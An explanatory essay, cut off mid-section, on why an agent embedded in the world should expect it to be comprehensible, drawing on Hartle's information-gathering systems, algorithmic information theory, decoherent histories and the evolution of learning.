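# Why an agent inside the world should expect to find it comprehensible

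## What does it mean for the world to be comprehensible to something inside it?

"The eternal mystery of the world is its comprehensibility," Albert Einstein wrote in *Physics & reality* (1936). He meant comprehensibility in its "most modest sense", which is that a thinker can bring some order into sense impressions by forming general concepts, relating them to one another and tying them to experience. For example, someone sees a brown shape, bumps into it in the dark, sees it again in the morning, and forms the concept of a table. Einstein thought it a miracle that such concepts work. James Hartle (2016) replied in *Why Our Universe Is Comprehensible* that the people who do the understanding are themselves physical systems in the world, and that such systems could not exist without some order to exploit.

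In *On the Rational Order of the World* (1952), a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein explained why the world's order puzzled him. He argued that, before looking, one should expect a chaotic world that no mind could grasp, or at most the kind of order that people impose themselves, like the alphabetical order of words in a dictionary. People can alphabetise any list of words, so their success reveals nothing about the language. People also invented the axioms of Newton's theory of gravitation, but the theory would have failed if the Moon had moved differently. Its success requires "a high degree of ordering of the objective world".

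Einstein's 1936 essay and his letter raise slightly different puzzles. The essay concerns the existence of some order among sense impressions, while the letter concerns the success of Newton's theory of gravitation, which requires much more order. An explanation of why tables stay put might therefore leave Newton's success as mysterious as before. Hartle declined to settle what Einstein meant, but noted that the 1936 passage covers everyday experience as well as remote places such as the interior of the Sun.

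### Frogs, bacteria and thermostats

Hartle's term for a thing that does the understanding is "information gathering and utilizing system", or IGUS. A plainer name is information-gathering subsystem. It is a roughly localised part of the universe with three properties:

- It acquires information about its environment.
- It uses the regularities in that information to update a model, or "schema", of its environment.
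- It acts on the model's predictions, and usually acquires new information as it does so.

Hartle coined the term with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Textbook quantum mechanics gives observers a central role, and they wanted a theory that would also cover the early universe, before there were any observers. Hartle (2021) explained in *What are the Realities?* that the notion keeps much of what matters about a human observer but leaves out consciousness, which is hard to describe in physical terms.

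On Hartle's account, a frog that catches a fly has a crude and probably hard-wired version of Newton's laws of motion. Signals from the eye take time to reach the brain, so a frog that struck where its eye placed the fly would strike behind it. The review *Temporal vision* describes an experiment in which Aho and colleagues studied this delay in toads. The researchers moved dummy worms at constant speed in very dim light and worked out from nerve-cell recordings where the retina placed the worm's head at each moment. At the lowest light level, about one twenty-thousandth of full moonlight, a snap at that spot would always have missed, but the toads often hit. The toads must have extrapolated the motion, which works only where moving things tend to keep moving as they did before.

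The frog also relies on the facts that flies are food and that they gather near ponds. These facts do not follow from the laws of physics. Hartle attributes them to "frozen accidents", chance events whose consequences spread. The frog's model is narrow. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) reported that a frog will starve amid plentiful food if none of it moves.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can navigate with very little information. It swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. As it swims, it senses whether the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising or falling, and this governs when it next tumbles. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) estimate that a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits of information per second in a centimetre-long gradient.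 That is equivalent to one yes-or-no answer every hundred seconds, yet the cell climbs the gradient at close to the highest speed possible with so little information. It can do this because a concentration that has just been rising will probably keep rising if the cell continues in the same direction.

Hartle's examples also include the thermostat, which fits the definition badly. A thermostat switches the heating on or off according to the temperature, but it never updates a model. The engineer who designed it did the modelling, knowing that heating warms a room. In 2021, shortly after making a schema part of the definition, Hartle conceded that not every such system develops one. Gell-Mann was stricter, and in an interview for Web of Stories he described systems that compress the regularities in their data into a compact schema. In his account, rival schemata compete, and their results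 in the world determine which survive. In biological evolution, he said, the schema is the genotype. By that definition, a hard-wired frog did not have to learn how flies move, because its lineage had already done so. The choice of definition matters because the less a system has to learn, the less order its existence requires, and a thermostat requires little more than a room that warms up when the heating is on.

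### The view from inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than the world she is trying to understand, she is made of the same stuff, and her own choices are facts about that world. An embedded agent is one that, like Emmy, is a very small physical part of the world it reasons about.

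*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea. One of its example worlds is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a pattern occupying a finite patch of the grid. However large that patch is, the grid as a whole has more capacity than the agent.

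Physicists have mostly described the world as if from outside it. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) observe in *The View from Within* that in the Newtonian picture, the positions and momenta of all particles fix the future, and physicists often assume that an observer could measure them precisely. Physicists usually leave out the physical process of measurement.

Einstein's puzzle is a real one for a spectator outside the world, and Hartle agrees that there is no evident reason why a system watched from outside should have any regularities. An agent inside the world, however, depends for its existence on some of the regularities it is asking about, much as someone who asks aloud why the air is breathable depends on breathing it. Hartle concludes that "Why is the universe comprehensible?" is not really a question. That goes too far. The agent's dependence on regularities explains why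 nobody asks the question in a world without them, but it doesn't explain where the regularities came from or how far they extend.

Emmy is also smaller than her world, which changes the problem. Alexei could cope with a patternless game by memorising it, but Emmy cannot store her world, so she can predict it only if a model much smaller than the world is good enough.

### What a small model can leave out

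Hartle uses "regularity" to mean a reliable correlation between events at different times or places. Newton's laws describe regularities in time. The even spread of matter over distances above several hundred megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about three million light years) is a regularity in space.

Finding regularities usually requires coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few variables and ignoring the rest. For example, an astronomer who predicts the Moon's orbit follows its centre of mass, at certain times and to a certain accuracy, and ignores the Moon's rotation and the particles inside it. Explaining the Moon's slight wobble takes a finer description. Comprehension therefore depends on the choice of variables and the level of detail. In quantum theory, some coarse-graining is necessary because completely detailed histories of the universe interfere with one another, so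 the ordinary rules of probability do not apply to them.

A small agent could not learn without coarse-graining, for a reason that Li (2026) sets out in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*. To learn that one thing follows another, an agent has to meet the same situation more than once. Suppose its eye has only 100 pixels, each black or white, which allows about 10³⁰ images. If all were equally likely, an agent that saw one image a second for a century would have about four chances in a trillion of ever seeing any image twice. Let it sort the images into 1,000 equally likely kinds, and a hundred seconds give it a 99% chance of a repeat. (Real images are far from equally likely, but that is already a regularity.)

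Kinds must predict one another as well as repeat. Sorting images by whether they have an odd or even number of black pixels produces constant repeats but will rarely predict anything worth knowing. Whether any kinds predict one another depends on the world. A gas has such kinds, so an engineer can predict how it expands without following a single molecule. Li argues that if every event depended sensitively on the exact position of every atom, nothing smaller than the universe could predict anything.

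An embedded agent's coarse-graining is much coarser than quantum theory requires. It uses only a few of the universe's variables, as Gell-Mann and Hartle (1990) noted in *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology*.

### Description length and the universal distribution

Computer scientists have an exact way to say how much order something contains. Compare two strings of 32 digits:

```
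01010101010101010101010101010101
11010001100101110100111000101100
```

The upper string can be described as "16 repetitions of 01". The lower one looks like a record of coin tosses, and there is no obvious way to describe it except digit by digit. The description length of a string, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed general-purpose computer. A different computer changes the result by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, as Hutter (2007) explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. That constant could be larger than the difference between two 32-digit strings, so the comparison is clearer if both strings continue to a million digits. The alternating string still has a very short program, since only the number of repetitions has changed. Genuine coin tosses would almost certainly need a program about a million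 bits long, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

Prediction and compression go together. Anyone who has seen twenty digits of the alternating string can tell what comes next, whereas past coin tosses give no reason to expect 0 rather than 1 next. If some rule guessed a long string of tosses noticeably better than chance, the rule plus a compact list of its mistakes would describe the string more briefly than listing every toss, so the string would have a pattern.

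Comprehension requires more than compression. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin equated the two, but Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue against this with an example. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating its recurring terms, but would have learned nothing about the planets. For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding something means having a model of how its parts depend on one another. Whatever the model predicts doesn't need to be stored separately. A world that its inhabitants can understand must therefore be compressible, but they might still fail to understand a compressible world because, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, a short description can require extensive computation before it yields a prediction.

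Einstein's claim that one should expect chaos is a claim about a prior, the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. The reasoner then updates the prior to a posterior by raising the probabilities of hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowering those of hypotheses that predicted it badly. Suppose the prior treats every string of a million 0s and 1s as equally likely. Chaos is then overwhelmingly probable, as Einstein said, and the reasoner can never learn to expect order. Even after 900,000 digits of perfect alternation, half of the strings that fit those digits continue with a 1 and half with a 0, so the probability of each is still one half.

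The universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is a different prior. Its hypotheses are programs, and a program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets the weight

$$w(p) \propto 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

so that each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. Suppose, for illustration, that "print 01 forever" takes 20 bits and "print 01 ten times, then 1 forever" takes 35. After twenty alternating digits both programs fit the data, but the shorter has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight, and the reasoner confidently expects a 0. For any sequence that a program can generate, Hutter reports, these predictions rapidly converge on the right ones. None of this dissolves Einstein's puzzle. A reasoner who adopts the universal distribution has assumed that simple worlds are likelier, and Einstein could answer that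 this is the very thing he found miraculous.

### Local, global and lasting regularity

People who call the world comprehensible may mean that it has local, global or lasting regularity. Local regularity holds over the region, period and scale that a subsystem depends on. A frog needs flies to move smoothly over its own pond during its lifetime, and *E. coli* needs a gradient that holds steady over a few runs. Global regularity also holds far outside that region and scale, as simple universal laws would. Hartle thinks our universe has global regularity, since classical physics appears to work throughout the part we can see, and a traveller to a distant galaxy would rely on it there. Lasting regularity will continue to hold in the future.

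Each can occur without the others. A string might alternate for a thousand digits and then become random. An agent living among the early digits would have all the regularity it could use, but only locally. The same laws might hold in every galaxy today and fail everywhere tomorrow. Or one orderly region might persist forever in an otherwise random universe.

An argument for one of the three therefore need not support the others. The existence of an information-gathering subsystem bears most directly on local regularity, so Hartle writes that the universe must be comprehensible "at least at the level necessary for IGUSes to function". His confidence about distant galaxies comes from observation instead. Newton's theory of gravitation, Einstein's own example of the miracle, is a case of global regularity, and so is the success of mathematics in physics that later puzzled the physicist Eugene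 Wigner. A frog can function without knowing the law that governs the Moon. As for the future, Hartle wrote in 2021 that the universe should stay roughly uniform on the largest scales for several billion years. He inferred this from careful observation and Einstein's equation for gravity, assuming that the equation will continue to hold.

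## Why must a world that contains such a subsystem be regular?

Hartle gives his argument in a few informal sentences. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An information-gathering subsystem builds a model from regularities in the information it acquires, and acts on the model's predictions.
2. Such subsystems can evolve, function and multiply only where there are regularities for them to exploit.
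3. To comprehend a world is to discover and understand its regularities.
4. Therefore, a world that contains such subsystems is comprehensible, at least at the level they need in order to function.

The first premise is a definition, and the third is Hartle's interpretation of Einstein's word. The argument depends almost entirely on the second. Hartle defends it by appealing to evolution, whose imperatives he lists as "get food yes", "be food no" and "make more yes". An animal that predicts no better than chance gains nothing from the resources its eyes and brain use.

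None of these steps depends on quantum mechanics, so they would apply equally to creatures in Conway's Game of Life. Hartle set the argument in a quantum universe because he thinks the real one is quantum. This adds a difficulty not covered by the premises, because a regularity is a correlation between events, and defining the events in quantum theory takes some effort.

### A quantum universe in a box

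Hartle's model universe is a closed box at least 20,000 megaparsecs (about 65 billion light years) across. It contains everything, including galaxies, physicists and their instruments, so there are no observers outside it. He leaves out quantum gravity so that space and time are fixed and "earlier" and "later" have clear meanings. A theory of the box consists of the Hamiltonian $H$, which governs how the contents change, and the quantum state $|\Psi\rangle$. Together they give probabilities for the box's possible histories.

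A history is a sequence of events. The simplest kind is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Moon's centre of mass is in a certain region at noon, and whether it is in the neighbouring region an hour later. Each answer corresponds to a projection operator $P$, which keeps the part of the quantum state that agrees with the answer and removes the rest. Applying the operators in order of time yields a "branch" for the history $\alpha$, and the squared length of the branch is the candidate for its probability:

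$$|\Psi_\alpha\rangle = P_n(t_n)\cdots P_1(t_1)\,|\Psi\rangle, \qquad p(\alpha) = \big\lVert\, |\Psi_\alpha\rangle \,\big\rVert^2$$

These numbers often fail to behave like probabilities. Suppose that an electron can reach a spot on a screen through either of two slits. The chance that it arrives should be the sum of the chances for the two routes, but quantum theory gives

$$\big\lVert\, |\Psi_1\rangle + |\Psi_2\rangle \,\big\rVert^2 = p_1 + p_2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}\,\langle \Psi_1 | \Psi_2 \rangle$$

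The last term is the interference between the two histories, and it can be positive or negative. Histories "decohere" when the overlap $\langle \Psi_\alpha | \Psi_\beta \rangle$ is negligible for every pair in the set, and the ordinary rules of probability then hold. Hartle calls a decoherent set of coarse-grained histories a "realm".

Decoherence usually comes from variables that a description leaves out. If the electron scatters air molecules differently at each slit, the two branches also differ in the state of the molecules, and their overlap shrinks towards zero. This doesn't require an observer. *Quantum Buzzwords* (Hartle, 2020) gives the example of mica, in which decaying impurities leave tracks in random directions whether or not any person or animal looks at them.

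The quasiclassical realm matters most to the argument. We construct it by dividing the box into small volumes and following the average energy, momentum and number of particles in each volume at a series of times. A frog or a planet is a pattern in these averages. If the volumes are large enough for the histories to decohere, the most probable histories mostly follow the laws of classical physics.

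This kind of decoherence seems to arise easily. *First Principles Numerical Demonstration of Emergent Decoherent Histories* (2023) describes a simulation of two identical bodies that exchange energy. The researchers tracked only which of three broad energy bands each body was in, over histories of two to five steps, and varied the number of quantum states from 5 to 50,000. Interference fell roughly as one over the square root of that number. Since the number of states grows exponentially with the number of particles, an everyday object should show practically no interference.

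The same simulation shows that decoherence does not guarantee much order. The researchers started the two bodies in equilibrium. In the most probable three-step history nothing changed, while in other histories heat flowed from the hotter body to the colder one, or the other way. All of these histories decohered well. A subsystem that needs heat to flow reliably from hot to cold therefore needs more than decoherence, and Hartle traces that regularity to the low entropy of the early universe. Decoherence ensures that there are events with probabilities, but whether those events follow a pattern depends on $H$, $|\Psi\rangle$ and chance.

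### Laws and frozen accidents

Some regularities follow with high probability from $H$ and $|\Psi\rangle$. Hartle's examples include Newton's laws of motion, Maxwell's equations, and the laws of thermodynamics. All of them approximate the underlying quantum theory, and quantum events can interrupt them.

The habits of flies have a different origin. Fly species resemble one another because they share ancestors, and they differ because of mutations and other accidents since. A mutation starts in one animal, but if that animal's descendants flourish, there may eventually be billions of copies, so a frog that has met a few flies can predict what the next will be like. This regularity began as an accident, and with different luck the same laws of physics would have produced different flies or none. Such regularities are also hard to express mathematically, whereas the laws fit into short equations.

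Laws hold over much greater distances than frozen accidents do. A frog moved to another galaxy could still rely on Newton's laws to aim its tongue, but it would have no reason to expect prey there. Its survival at home depends on both kinds of regularity, so the fact that it survives does not reveal how much of the order it exploits is universal law and how much is local history. That is a good reason to read Hartle's conclusion as a claim about local regularity. Laws do have a kind of priority, since an accident stays frozen only if something preserves it. Fly genes, for example, need chemistry that works the same way from one generation to the next, though only in the places where flies live.

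### Why regularity is not enough

Hartle thinks that subsystems of this kind need randomness and complexity as well as regularity. They need regularity to build a model. They need randomness to evolve, because a chance fluctuation may have produced the right chemistry for the first life, and because species depend on mutation. By complexity he means roughly that the world offers various niches in which different ways of exploiting regularities succeed. A self-driving car is also such a subsystem, but it doesn't arise by evolution, so it could work in a world without chance events if somebody had built it.

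He applies these requirements to four epochs of cosmic history:

- **The epoch of quantum gravity** lasted for about the first 10⁻⁴³ seconds. The geometry of space and time itself fluctuated wildly, so nothing could count as a localised part of the universe.
- **The early universe** was a hot plasma, the same everywhere to about one part in 100,000. This is a great deal of regularity, but there was nothing to gain by exploiting it, because every place was like every other.
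- **The middle universe** began as the plasma cooled and atoms formed. Gravity amplified the tiny differences in density into galaxies, stars and planets. Here there are regularities to learn and also differences that make learning them worthwhile.
- **The late universe** will expand exponentially. Stars will burn out, black holes will evaporate, and density and temperature will approach zero. The universe will be highly regular again, and again there will be nothing to do with the regularity.

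Only the middle period of the universe's history suits information-gathering subsystems, and that is when they exist. This is a weak test of Hartle's argument, since he knew the answer in advance and gives no way to measure complexity. A lack of usable energy would also rule out the late universe, even without considering complexity. Hartle hoped that experiments on evolving bacteria might eventually vary the mixture of regularity, randomness and complexity in the laboratory.

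The early universe was very regular and contained no such subsystems, so regularity is not sufficient for them, even if it is necessary. An embedded agent also should not expect its world to be as orderly as possible. If the agent evolved, its world has contained enough chance to produce variation and enough variety to make prediction useful, so the agent should expect some surprises.

### From past order to expected order

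If Hartle's argument works as he intends, it shows that any world containing such subsystems has some regularity. This conclusion is about worlds, so an agent inside one needs further premises before it can expect regularity in its own future.

The "only" in premise 2 is slightly too strong. A machine that looks for patterns in coin tosses will sometimes find one, and if it bets on the pattern, it will sometimes win. Its chance of guessing five tosses in a row is 1 in 32. When this happens, it briefly acquires information, updates a model and acts successfully on its predictions in a world with no regularities to exploit. But it almost certainly can't keep this up, since the chance of guessing 100 tosses in a row is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Success is therefore hardly any evidence of regularity at first, but becomes overwhelming evidence if it continues for long enough. An agent that wants to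 use the argument must therefore know that it has functioned for a good while, and is not something like a chance assembly of particles with false memories (a "Boltzmann brain").

Grant that it does know this. Let $E$ be the fact that the agent has functioned until now. Whatever prior the agent starts with, as long as it gives some probability to worlds containing long-lived subsystems, learning $E$ all but eliminates the worlds where there was no local regularity to sustain it:

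$$P(\text{regular here so far} \mid E) \approx 1$$

This result is valuable because it holds even on the prior that led Einstein to expect chaos. Most worlds on that prior contain no long-lived subsystem, and so no agent to ask why its world is regular. But whether the regularity is likely to continue still depends on the prior. On Einstein's prior, the chance that a pattern continues for another twenty digits is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, however long it has already held. An agent that accepts this prior and every step of Hartle's argument should conclude that its world has been comprehensible so far but is about to stop being so.

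To expect regularity, the agent must also assume that regularities of the kind that sustained it tend to last. The universal distribution would supply this premise, but Hartle's argument does not, because the existence of a subsystem today depends on what has happened up to today.

A subsystem can also exploit a regularity without comprehending it. *E. coli* climbs its gradient without understanding any chemistry, so the conclusion may guarantee very little comprehensibility.

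### Could such a subsystem live in a different realm?

The premises require regularity, and in Hartle's universe the obvious place to find it is the quasiclassical realm. But $H$ and $|\Psi\rangle$ also predict other realms, built from other variables. Some are incompatible with ours, in the sense that no more detailed realm contains both. They would give complementary accounts of the universe, somewhat as a particle's position and momentum do, and quantum mechanics does not favour one over another. Hartle left open whether some of these realms have information-gathering subsystems of their own, because nobody has a sufficiently general definition of such a subsystem, but he conjectured that highly predictable realms would have them. In 2020 he was still asking this question, and wondered whether humans could communicate with such subsystems.

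Humans pay attention almost exclusively to the quasiclassical realm, and Gell-Mann and Hartle first gave an evolutionary explanation for this. In *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* they wrote that an information-gathering subsystem "evolves to exploit" a particular quasiclassical realm or set of realms. Hartle's lectures *The Quantum Mechanics of Cosmology* (2018), which date from a 1989 winter school, add that these realms are regular enough for simple, easily evolved algorithms to predict.

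In a footnote to the 2016 essay, Hartle withdrew this answer as a mistake, because there is "no historical evidence for such selection". The objection is a good one, because natural selection works on competing variants, and no population of frogs ever tried a different realm. Frogs and their ancestors are patterns in quasiclassical variables. Hartle's new answer was that humans are a feature of this realm and so did not pick it.

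The footnote cites the philosopher Simon Saunders, who reported in another article from the same year, *Decoherence, relative states, and evolutionary adaptation* (1993), that a model of evolutionary adaptation implies decoherence. This fits Hartle's new answer well, because if adaptation requires decoherence, then decoherent histories must exist before anything can adapt, and adaptation cannot select them.

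Four years after the retraction, Hartle wrote, without mentioning the footnote, that living things "plausibly" evolved to exploit the regularities of the quasiclassical realm. The two statements are compatible if the later one is about selection within the realm. Frogs that predicted the motion of flies better left more descendants, which explains why frogs are good at it but not why there are frogs and flies rather than other sorts of things.

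### Will the quasiclassical realm persist?

Dowker and Kent (1996), in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*, raised a more serious problem. "Consistent histories" is another name for the framework Hartle uses. Suppose a set of histories describes the world in quasiclassical terms up to tonight. Tomorrow's part of the description can keep following the average energy and momentum in small volumes, but it can also switch to other variables and still satisfy the consistency conditions. Dowker and Kent argued that the typical continuation is not quasiclassical. The formalism assigns probabilities to the histories within each set, but none to the sets themselves, so it gives no reason to expect tomorrow to be quasiclassical.

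They illustrate this with the Moon. Suppose the Earth stays in its expected orbit throughout next Thursday. We would like to deduce that the Moon does too. The formalism almost certainly doesn't allow this, because some descriptions almost certainly treat the Earth quasiclassically but are inconsistent with treating the Moon that way. The deduction works only if we assume from the start that the right variables describe the Moon.

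This resembles the problem of lasting regularity, but the failure would be odder. In the string of digits, the pattern stops. Here $H$ and $|\Psi\rangle$ stay the same and the quasiclassical description is still available, but we lack a reason why an agent's experience should follow that description and no other.

Dowker and Kent thought that explaining the world's regularity by the nature of the information-gathering subsystems in it would take a theory of experience, which nobody has. The theory would have to derive, from a physical description of a subsystem, which variables correspond to what it experiences. They also found the notion of such a subsystem too vague for the purpose. It is unclear, for example, whether a human ends at the skin, at the brain or somewhere in the surroundings. Two sets of histories might describe the same subsystem identically for half its life and then diverge,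 and the formalism does not determine which set the subsystem should use to predict its future.

Hartle's later view, that humans are features of the quasiclassical realm, suggests a reply. If a person is a quasiclassical pattern, no one will ever experience the end of quasiclassicality. Dowker and Kent had considered a similar idea, in which countless near-copies of each person perish as quasiclassicality dissolves and the survivors wonder at their luck, but they did not take it seriously. Under this reply, the agent can be sure that the world will be quasiclassical for as long as the agent exists, but not that the agent will exist tomorrow.

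According to *Incompatible Multiple Consistent Sets of Histories and Measures of Quantumness* (2017), defenders of the approach usually answer that it gives probabilities within a chosen set and does not specify which sets are realised. This is a fair account of the formalism, but it concedes the point at issue. Dowker and Kent wanted to add a principle that selects the right set. Even that might not be enough, because *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) describes a "branch selection problem" that remains after everyone has agreed on the set. There may be a great many histories that look equally classical, and only a small fraction of them contain observers with reliable records of their past.

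So Hartle's framework allows a quasiclassical world but doesn't explain why anyone should expect it to continue. This objection doesn't undermine his three premises, because they concern what a subsystem needs while it functions.

### What copying requires

Even if a subsystem could do without classical mechanics, it would still need a source of information. Strasberg (2026) points out in *Redundant Records of the Past* that in a universe with a pure quantum state, observers can have records, such as dinosaur fossils, only of past events whose histories decohere. Premise 1 therefore requires decoherence, since a subsystem cannot update a model on events that leave no trace. For several observers to agree on what happened, many copies of the record must also exist in different places.

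Copying is also central to Adlam, McQueen and Waegell's argument in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025). They set three conditions for agency. An agent must be able to build a model of its world, use the model to compare the consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the best action. They then ask whether a purely quantum system could meet these conditions, meaning a system that never decoheres or collapses, in surroundings with no preferred basis. A basis is a set of mutually exclusive states, such as "here" and "there", and it is preferred if things are reliably in one of those states.

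The first obstacle is the no-cloning theorem. Suppose that a device copies a quantum bit whenever the bit is in the state $|0\rangle$ or the state $|1\rangle$. Quantum evolution is linear, so the device's effect on a superposition is fixed by its effect on these two states:

$$\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; \alpha|00\rangle + \beta|11\rangle$$

Here $|00\rangle$ means that the original and the copy are both in the state $|0\rangle$. Two real copies of the superposition would also include terms in which the two bits differ:

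$$\alpha^2|00\rangle + \alpha\beta\,\big(|01\rangle + |10\rangle\big) + \beta^2|11\rangle$$

The two expressions agree only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. No device can copy every state.

An agent has to copy information twice, once from its surroundings into its model and again to try out each possible action on the model. It might avoid the first copying by removing the state from its surroundings, but then its model would describe something that is no longer there. Imperfect copies do not help much. A copy's fidelity is the probability that it passes a test for being the original. A state picked at random has an average fidelity of 1/2, while the best possible device makes two copies with a fidelity of 5/6 each, falling towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows.

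Adlam and colleagues then make the agent's task easier by surrounding it with identical copies of the state. It can now test every action, but it still cannot reliably choose the best. In one of their examples, the agent wants a quantum bit to be in the state $|0\rangle$ and can either leave the bit alone or flip it. The bit starts in a superposition that would be measured as $|0\rangle$ with probability 75%, so leaving it alone is the better choice. The agent's circuit tests both actions on spare copies and uses the results to control what happens to the real bit. Because the test results are themselves in superposition, the circuit applies a mixture of the two actions, and the probability of measuring $|0\rangle$ falls to 62.5%, which is worse than if the agent had left the bit alone without deliberating.

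These difficulties disappear if the agent knows a basis that contains the states around it. It can then copy those states perfectly and act on a clear result. Decoherence provides such a basis, usually approximate position, which is how people can deliberate in a quantum universe. This holds even in Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which there is no collapse and people are entirely quantum systems.

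The result covers fewer things than Hartle's definition. Adlam and colleagues deliberately leave out thermostats, and note that a system that performs a single calculation on each input needs no copying, so it could be purely quantum. A hard-wired frog might be closer to such a system than to a person choosing between walking and taking the bus. The result also concerns classicality rather than regularity. A record of a million coin tosses is classical and anyone can copy it, but it is useless for predicting the next toss. An agent that deliberates needs facts that it can copy and that follow some pattern.

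### A regular world that outruns a finite memory

Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, describe a world that has a simple pattern and classical events, but which no finite classical model can follow forever. It is a clock that ticks a random number of times, breaks, and starts again. The probability that it ticks exactly $\ell$ times before breaking is

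$$P(\ell) = \lambda^{\ell}\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\ell\alpha}{2}\right) \quad \text{for } \ell \ge 1$$

with the remaining probability on its breaking at once. Here $\lambda$ is at most one half, and $\alpha$ is an irrational multiple of $\pi$.

At each step an agent can wait, take a fixed penalty to reset the clock ("maintain"), or bet that the clock will tick once more ("probe"). Probing also resets the clock. The best action depends on the chance of another tick. That chance rises and falls as the clock gets older, and because $\alpha$ is an irrational multiple of $\pi$, the pattern never exactly repeats. The better choice therefore keeps switching between probing and maintaining, without following a fixed cycle.

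Each time the agent waits and hears a tick, a classical model applies the same update to its memory. If the memory is finite, repeating that update eventually brings the model's predictions close to a fixed cycle, but the clock never settles into one. Lumbreras and colleagues proved that over an endless run of ticks, every finite classical model either comes arbitrarily close to rating the two best actions as equally good at moments when one is clearly better, or recommends a worse action at least half the time in the long run. A quantum model whose memory is a single three-level system makes no errors, because it can store the clock's age as an angle that turns by $\alpha$ at each tick.

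A regular world can therefore be impossible for a finite classical subsystem to model exactly, even when its law fits on one line. This limit would hardly matter to anything living there. With $\lambda = 0.4$, which Lumbreras and colleagues used in their numerical example, fewer than two runs in a hundred million reach twenty ticks. A seven-bit classical memory could count the ticks and look up the right probability for each age up to 127, and longer runs would practically never occur.

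The example also shows that a subsystem can use quantum machinery internally even when the events it records are classical. The clock's ticks and the agent's actions and rewards are all classical, so the agent can record and copy them as Adlam and colleagues require, but the memory that follows the clock best is quantum. For premise 2, the regularities must be ones that a subsystem of limited size can follow for as long as it needs to.

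## How much regularity does learning need, and of what kind?

Following a regularity takes energy and time. Eyes and brains use energy, and an animal that stops to sniff the air isn't eating. A subsystem therefore gains from a regularity only if the improvement in its actions outweighs the energy and time used to detect it.

Suppose that an animal looks for food each day either in the shade or in the sun. The food is in the shade with probability *p* = 0.6. The animal's payoff is 1 if it looks in the right place and 0 if it doesn't. It can sniff first, at a cost of *c* = 0.1, and the scent points to the right place with probability *q*, wherever the food is. An animal that never sniffs does best by always going to the shade, which earns 0.6 on average. An animal that follows the scent earns *q* − *c*, so sniffing pays when

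$$q - c > p$$

Using a scent that is right 90% of the time earns the animal 0.8, which makes it worth the effort. If the scent is right only 65% of the time, the animal earns just 0.55 by using it and should go straight to the shade instead.

Sniffing doesn't help in two extreme cases. If the food is always in the shade (*p* = 1), even a perfect scent would not change what the animal does, and sniffing would still reduce its reward by 0.1. If the scent is no better than a coin toss (*q* = 0.5), following it yields 0.4, which is less than the animal would get by always visiting the likelier place. Sniffing helps only if the food's location varies while the relation between scent and food stays fairly steady. This illustrates Hartle's view that information-gathering subsystems need some variety as well as regularity.

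### Change between generations

An animal can use its own experience as the cue, and how good that cue is depends on how fast the world changes compared with how long the animal lives. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens published a model that separates predictability within a lifetime from predictability between generations. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion that learning is an advantage where events change between generations but are regular within each one.

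Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that an animal eats ten meals in its life, and that at any time one of two foods is good and the other is bad. An animal with an inborn preference always eats the same food. A learner chooses its first meal at random, and after that eats whichever food was good last time. On average, they get this many good meals:

| Which food is good | Inborn preference | Learner |
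|---|---|---|
| The same one in every generation | 10 | 9.5 |
| Random for each generation, then fixed for life | 5 | 9.5 |
| Random at every meal | 5 | 5 |

The first row assumes that natural selection has already produced the right preference. In the last row the two animals tie, so the learner would be worse off if learning had any disadvantage. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) found a similar tension in a model of foraging, where learning is most efficient when the environment changes little but most valuable when it does change.

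A world can also change in a regular way. If the good food switched at every meal, this learner would be wrong at every meal after the first, while a learner that expected the switch would again get 9.5 good meals. Each learner inherits an assumption about how its world changes, and does well only where that assumption is roughly right.

### Fruit flies and bitter fruit

Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes how he and Tadeusz Kawecki created conditions like those in the second row for fruit flies, in an experiment they first published in 2002. They kept eight experimental and eight control populations. In each generation, 150 flies from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage, where they could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies in the experimental cages contained quinine,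 which flies avoid. After that, neither jelly contained it. Mery and Kawecki bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had not contained quinine. They alternated the bitter fruit between generations, so that no inborn preference for either fruit would help for long. The control flies were never exposed to quinine.

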